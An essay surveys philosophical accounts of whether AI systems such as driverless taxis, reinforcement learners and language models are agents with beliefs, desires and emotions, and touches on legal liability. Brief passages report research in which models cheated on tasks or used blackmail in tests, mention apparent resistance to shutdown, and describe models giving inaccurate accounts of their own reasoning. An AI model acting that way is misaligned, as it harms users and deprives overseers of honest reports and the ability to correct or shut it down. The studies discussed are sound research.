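A driverless taxi steers, brakes and corrects its course much as a human driver does, but if it hits a cyclist, there is no driver to charge with careless driving. Computer scientists would call the taxi an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) collect seven definitions of "agent" from computer science in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything we can view as sensing its surroundings and acting on them, so even a thermostat would count. Philosophers who want to know whether the taxi really acts have turned to the criteria they use for people and animals, and those criteria give different answers.

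### Does a machine want anything?

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes that a machine would have free will if it met three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. It must have alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and desires must control what it does. The first and third conditions together come close to the standard account of action.

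He defines a belief as a representation of how things are, and a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved or a ranking of such states. To find out whether a machine has them, he borrows Dennett's intentional stance. Unlike Dennett, he treats successful explanation only as evidence of beliefs and desires, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't make her able to.

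He tests for control by asking whether the mental state makes a difference to the action. A person's intention to vote "yes" causes their arm to go up if the arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would still have gone up with it in similar circumstances. A machine would pass this test if its behaviour depended on its goals in the same way, and if those goals explained the behaviour better than its electrical states did.

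Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The usual objection is that they only produce words that statistically fit the words before, which is why Emily Bender and her colleagues called them "stochastic parrots" in 2021. List answers with Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that training might well produce an accurate picture of the world, because such a picture helps predict what people will write. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that individual units in some language models reliably encode places and dates.

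This is better evidence of beliefs than of desires, since a system can have a map without wanting to go anywhere. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi told a symposium in May 2026 that language models have neither beliefs nor desires. She thinks they only reproduce patterns in language, and that people mistake agent-like behaviour for proof of agency. List would reply that a low-level description of a machine doesn't rule out a higher-level one, just as people are made of cells and still have beliefs. That shows only that a machine could have mental states, which Hattiangadi can accept while denying that current machines do.

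List doesn't count every goal-seeking program as an agent. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the best move, but we can describe it equally well as a rule that turns each position into the next. He would attribute choice only where doing so clearly explains more, for instance where a system is too complex for any other explanation to be practical. But then a machine might stop being an agent because engineers had worked out how it operates. List could reply that the engineers' account would still miss a pattern we can see when we describe the machine in terms of its goals. Its agency would then depend on that pattern, however hard or easy the machine is to understand.

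Researchers build beliefs and desires into some machines. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze, where it may find cheese or get a shock. It can go left, go right or first look for a cue. Its beliefs are probabilities about the state of the maze, and its desires are preferences for certain observations, such as cheese. The program uses both to select a course of action, which may include checking the cue to reduce uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues present this as Davidson's account in mathematical form.

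Reversing the simulated agent's preferences would make it head for the shock, whatever name was given to the number that represents them. This is a reply to the objection that "preference" is only a label for a number. Anyone who still denies that the agent has a desire must think that a desire is more than a state that plays this role in producing behaviour, and should say what more is needed.

### Whose goals are they?

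In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems operate within pre-programmed objectives. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre similarly said at the May symposium that these systems interact with and adapt to their surroundings, but somebody else assigns their goals.

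The passenger in a driverless taxi sets the destination, but as Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI*, the taxi would be useless if the passenger also had to specify every action needed to get there. The taxi is therefore unlike Frankfurt's spider, whose legs a boy moves with strings. "Pre-programmed" is also a rather poor description of language models, since general learning methods and a great deal of text shape their behavior, which nobody writes out as rules.

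People don't choose all their goals from scratch either. Jeff Sebo, another speaker at the symposium, warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than humans, who are shaped by biology and upbringing. A man whose strict parents made him love cleanliness is still acting when he scrubs the bath. The origin of a desire may affect whether an action is fully someone's own, but it doesn't seem to determine whether they acted at all.

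Many systems also do nothing until someone gives them an instruction. List compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives this more weight, saying that a chatbot that waits for a prompt lacks even minimal autonomy. Neither concludes from this that the system has no goals once it starts acting.

### Learning what an action leads to

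In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) looks at how a system came to behave as it does. He begins with Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour is action if a creature has learned to produce it in response to an inner state that indicates something about the world. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when its visual system registers them. A thermostat's behaviour doesn't count as action on this theory because thermostats don't learn.

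But Butlin thinks Dretske's theory counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, a program from 2012, sorts pictures into a thousand categories. In training, it received a picture, assigned a probability to each category and received the correct label. An automatic procedure then adjusted the program to make that label more probable next time. Eventually the pattern of activity that occurred with pictures of pandas produced the label "panda". AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

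For Butlin, the important fact about AlexNet is that its answers do not affect what it receives next, whereas in *reinforcement learning* a program's outputs do. A game-playing program, for example, receives the current state of the game and produces a move. It then receives the new state and a number called the reward, but nobody tells it which move would have been right. A move that brings no reward now may be the only way to a large reward later, so the program has to learn what its moves lead to.

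One such program learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. For each state *s* and action *a*, it estimates a value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward it can expect to follow. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of this difference:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state. The discount γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

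Suppose picking up a key earns no points but lets the program open a chest, which is worth 10 points and ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each estimate moves by half the difference. The first time the program opens the chest, the difference is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25. If the program can either pick up the key or take a coin that is worth 1 point and ends the game, it will now favour the key, although picking up the key has never earned it any points.

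Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if it has learned to produce outputs in a way that is sensitive to their consequences over a whole series of interactions. Most reinforcement learners meet this condition, but the image classifier AlexNet does not.

Butlin's view has the odd consequence that two programs could play a game identically even though only one of them is an agent. Engineers could record what the trained game-player does in every state and use AlexNet's method to teach a second program to copy it. Butlin says the second program wouldn't be an agent, because agency depends on history. He accepts that even a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't be an agent at first. That is hard to believe if the replica immediately climbs out and asks for help.

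In 2022 Butlin denied that language models trained only to predict text were agents, since their predictions during training did not affect the text they received next. But he thought a chatbot would be an agent if it predicted a user's replies, evaluated where the conversation might go and chose its words accordingly. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks with many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. By Butlin's criterion, a model trained this way has a much better claim to be an agent than one trained only to predict text.

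### Habit and foresight in machines

The Atari program is *model-free*. It stores how good each action is in each situation, but not what the action will bring about. A *model-based* program also stores what each action will bring about. Butlin's example, R-Max, keeps one table of the state each action leads to and another of the reward to expect in each state. To choose an action, it works through every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length and takes the first action of the best one.

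Dung compares the model-free method to habit and the model-based one to goal-directed control. The difference would show up in a version of the devaluation test that psychologists use on rats. Suppose someone empties the chest, and each program opens it in a few games that start next to the chest with the key in hand. R-Max changes the reward in its table, looks ahead and takes the coin in the next full game. The model-free program lowers its estimate for opening the chest, but its estimate for picking up the key stays at 2.25 until it picks up the key again and the lower value passes back. Until then it goes for the key, like the overtrained rats that kept pressing a lever for spoiled food.

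So if the model-free program has a desire, that desire doesn't represent a goal. The program favours picking up the key without representing the chest as what the key is for. This is surprisingly close to Davidson's pro-attitude towards actions of a certain kind, but nothing in the program clearly functions as the belief he pairs with that attitude.

R-Max does have something like the belief that the key leads to the chest. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which use a model to search ahead can do what we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Given the program's goal, the fact that the key leads to the chest is a reason to pick up the key. The program represents this fact and picks up the key because of it.

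Dung objects that this is just goal-directed control. Motor representations in the brain may also help to calculate the outcomes of movements, but we don't say that someone acts for a reason whenever this happens. He thinks reasons have to belong to the system itself, which may require an ability to reflect on them and endorse or reject them. This is a demanding requirement that Davidson didn't impose, and Huckleberry Finn protected Jim for a good reason that he never endorsed. The comparison with the brain isn't quite right either. A motor representation is one small part of a person, who may know nothing about it, whereas there is no larger agent that is unaware of R-Max's search and does the real choosing.

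### The vacuum cleaner and the larva

Dung prefers to rate systems separately on goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without help), acting for reasons, and planning, rather than draw a single line between agents and everything else. A system needs at least minimal goals to rate on the other dimensions, since a robot that moved entirely at random would have no goals to pursue independently. He thinks a chess program has such goals, because supposing that it is trying to capture the queen can help us predict its moves. A pocket calculator has none, because it doesn't keep seeking any particular state.

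Chai and Railton, in the July 2026 version of their working paper, list seven capacities instead. Their example of a simple agent is a "smart" robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of a room by moving around it, goes out periodically to check the dust, and turns itself on or off depending on the amount of dust. They don't rate it on each capacity, so the right-hand column is inferred from their description.

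| Capacity | What it involves | The vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Registering the surroundings, its own state and its options | Has a map and a dust reading |
| Goal-directedness | Having goals and using its resources to reach them | Works to keep the dust down |
| Expectation | Assigning expected values to possible behaviour | Little sign of this, since a simple threshold would do |
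| Decision-making | Selecting and starting behaviour | Turns itself on and off |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Carrying out sequences of actions over time | At most a route round the room |
| Learning | Revising expectations when results don't match them | Learns the map |
| Autonomy | Doing all this without outside control | Starts by itself, but people chose its task |

Chai and Railton rank the vacuum cleaner roughly level with a sponge larva, which swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. They see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is. A speck of dust that followed the same path round the room would not be an agent, because it would only be blown along by draughts.

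Profiles like these avoid pointless arguments about which system is more of an agent overall. By Dung's standards, a chatbot that waits for a prompt is less autonomous than the vacuum cleaner, though it may be far better at planning. The profiles also need updating. Dung wrote that language models on their own had no efficacy, since they only produced text, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe models connected to tools that let them view a computer screen, move the cursor and click.

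However, a profile of capacities doesn't settle the philosophical question. We can agree on every entry in the vacuum cleaner's profile and still disagree about whether it wants to keep the dust down.

### Nothing to lose

Xabier Barandiaran, who helped develop the account of minimal agency that covers bacteria, would say that the vacuum cleaner isn't an agent, because it doesn't maintain itself through its actions. At the symposium, he said that current AI may be better understood as intelligence without agency.

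In "Transforming Agency" (2024), Barandiaran and Lola Almendros apply the three conditions for minimal agency to language models such as ChatGPT, which they call a "library-that-talks". They argue that a language model fails two of the conditions because it isn't the product of its own activity and doesn't generate its own norms or goals. In their view, it only partly meets the third, being an active source, because it doesn't start or sustain the exchange.

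A robot whose battery runs out sits idle until someone plugs it in, whereas a bacterium that stops metabolising for long enough falls apart. This difference remains even if the robot seems to look after itself by returning to its charger when its battery runs low. Some people at the symposium wondered whether apparent resistance to shutdown in advanced AI systems was a sign of emerging agency. On Barandiaran's view, this wouldn't be enough for agency, because engineers can restart a model from a stored copy whether or not it resisted shutdown.

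It is less clear that something has to maintain itself in order to act. Clémence Bergerot applied very similar conditions to reinforcement learning at the same symposium and found rudimentary versions of all three, though designers fix the system's goals and its boundary with its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues had themselves allowed that norms can come from keeping up habits as well as from staying alive, so a machine without a metabolism might one day qualify as an agent. Dung objects that an account that excludes machines from the start can't describe how they differ from each other. It does seem that a theory of agency should distinguish between AlexNet and R-Max.

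### Would a network without a body look stupid?

Dreyfus objected that artificial neural networks lacked bodies, but in 2002 he welcomed them as a model of how experience can shape a skill without leaving behind rules or memories of particular occasions. Each example changes the strength of some connections, and the network then responds to similar inputs in similar ways.

Everything is similar to everything else in some respect, so if a network generalises in an unexpected way, we can say either that it has failed or that it was following a different similarity. Dreyfus thought that people generalise alike because their bodies are alike. They share an innate brain structure, they meet things in a similar order and with similar frequency, beginning with what is within reach, and similar things satisfy them. A network with no front or back, and no emotional response to failure, would almost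 certainly miss the similarities that are obvious to us, and would therefore look "hopelessly stupid" to us.

Language models have no body with a front and back, yet they converse fluently on almost any subject and write working software. Chai and Railton note that models trained from scratch on text became far more fluent than earlier systems built on explicit rules.

A defender of Dreyfus can say that the models depend indirectly on human bodies, because people with hands wrote the text they learned from, and how people write about cups and door handles already reflects that both are things to grasp. This is plausible, and it preserves the idea that the similarities humans recognize come from human bodies. But a defender who says this has to give up Dreyfus's prediction that a learner without such a body would be very unlikely to pick up those similarities.

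Robots are a fairer test of bodily skill. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that a small racing drone, which had learned to fly by reinforcement in a simulator, won most of its races against three human champions. It turned estimates of its position into flight commands many times a second. This is rather like Dreyfus's picture of skilled coping, and nobody would expect the drone to explain how it took a corner. Yet its designers had rewarded it for making progress towards the next gate. Dreyfus had noticed that in reinforcement learning the researcher defines success, whereas for an agent in the world success depends on satisfaction. The drone has the skill, but it is much less obvious that winning satisfies it.

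### Emotion vectors

Dreyfus said that a network would lack emotion, among other things. Researchers have since found states inside language models that influence their output in some of the ways emotions influence people. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

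Researchers took 171 words for emotions and had a language model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and averaged it for each emotion. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions and removed patterns that were also common in neutral text. What remained was an "emotion vector", a direction in which the model's activity shifts when that emotion is relevant. The vectors responded to more than emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the vectors' activity changed with the size of the dose.

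The researchers next drew up 64 activities and asked the model which it preferred in every possible pair. They turned the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

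To test whether the vectors caused the preferences, the researchers steered the model by adding a vector while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the effect of steering closely matched the original correlation. Steering also changed how often the model cheated on tasks or used blackmail in tests, so the vectors influence more than its answers to questions about preferences.

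Other researchers have steered other models with similar results, though some details are odd. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that the directions for emotions are consistent across languages, and that steering works even in Hindi, where it was weakest. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), steering worked in all nine models, but the measured shifts ranged from 17 to 7,591, mainly because the networks' activity is arranged differently, not because some have stronger emotions. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers steered a model towards joy or anger, and three raters who didn't know which was which agreed about the change in tone. The joyful text was fluent, but the angry text was mostly garbled swearing. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues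 (2026) found effects on multi-step tasks, though a stronger emotion didn't always produce a larger effect.

None of this establishes that a model feels anything. The vectors represent *concepts* of emotions, and they are also active when the text is about someone else's fear. A novelist can use her understanding of fear to decide what a frightened character will do next without being frightened herself. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, similarly explains that training pushes models to act like a character with human-like characteristics. Sofroniew and colleagues add that the same method could probably find vectors for hunger or physical soreness, and few people would conclude that the model was hungry. They say their results don't imply any subjective experience. They also found no lasting activity that would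 amount to a mood, though the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation. Luo Lab, a research group at Stanford, thinks it debatable whether such work can teach us about emotion in brains.

Even in people, a state may influence behaviour without being felt, as seems to have happened when thirsty students drank more after smiles they did not consciously see. Finding a state that influences a machine's behaviour therefore does not show whether the machine feels anything.

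Hume's calm passions hardly involve feeling, though, so an unfelt state might still count as a passion in his sense. Steering alone is weak evidence of that, because the researcher supplies the cause from outside, much as Penfield did with his electrode. The correlations help, since they show the vectors operating without intervention. But it remains unclear whose passion it would be. If the model is like an author and the chatbot like a character, a "hostile" vector may explain what the character does without giving the model a desire of its own.

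### Asking the machine why

A chatbot readily answers Anscombe's question "Why?", but its answers are no more reliable than those of the shoppers who explained their choice between identical stockings. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how one of Anthropic's models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

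Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can also be misleading. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often misidentify the causes of their own behaviour because they rely on general ideas about why people do things. The same may be true of language models. A model is trained on more of these ideas than any person has encountered, so we should expect it to produce convincing explanations whether or not they are true. To find out whether a belief or desire influenced a model's behaviour, researchers have to look inside the network or test how the behaviour changes in different circumstances.

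### What depends on the answer

Whether a machine represents a goal matters a good deal for predicting what it will do. If a road is closed, a taxi looking for a way to the station will try another route, while one that has only learned a fixed turn for each junction may get stuck. It also matters for preventing a system from doing something, since blocking one route is enough to stop a habit but a system with a goal may find another. Wilson and colleagues likewise argue that, as agents explore more to resolve uncertainty, outside controls become less effective and people will have to adjust the agents' preferences instead. Whether the machine feels anything makes no difference for these purposes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who are mainly interested in governance, don't require an artificial agent to have mental states like ours, since a robot can cross a room without beliefs about the room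 that resemble a person's.

The question also affects how people treat each other. Alexis Morin-Martel, another of the symposium's speakers, drew on Strawson's point that we ordinarily treat other people as answerable for what they do. He worries that as chatbots become harder to tell from people, we may start to suspect that whoever we are talking to isn't an agent, and stop treating human beings as answerable.

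Many legal wrongs depend on what someone intended or knew. If chatbots have no intentions, a company whose chatbot invents a damaging story about a real person might argue that nobody had the state of mind the law requires. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in "The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024) that the law can apply objective standards without finding an intention in the machine. It can either treat the program as if it had the intention that its behaviour would normally indicate, or require the people and companies who design and use it to take reasonable care.

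The law already does something similar with careless drivers, judging them more by their conduct than by what they were thinking. Under the proposal, courts needn't wait for philosophers to agree about machine desires. Discovering that machines do have desires wouldn't excuse the companies either. List himself thinks moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will, and apes have free will without much capacity for moral thought. So if the taxi hits a cyclist, a court following Ayres and Balkin could ask whether the company had properly tested the taxi's brakes and software, without deciding whether the taxi had wanted to get to the station.
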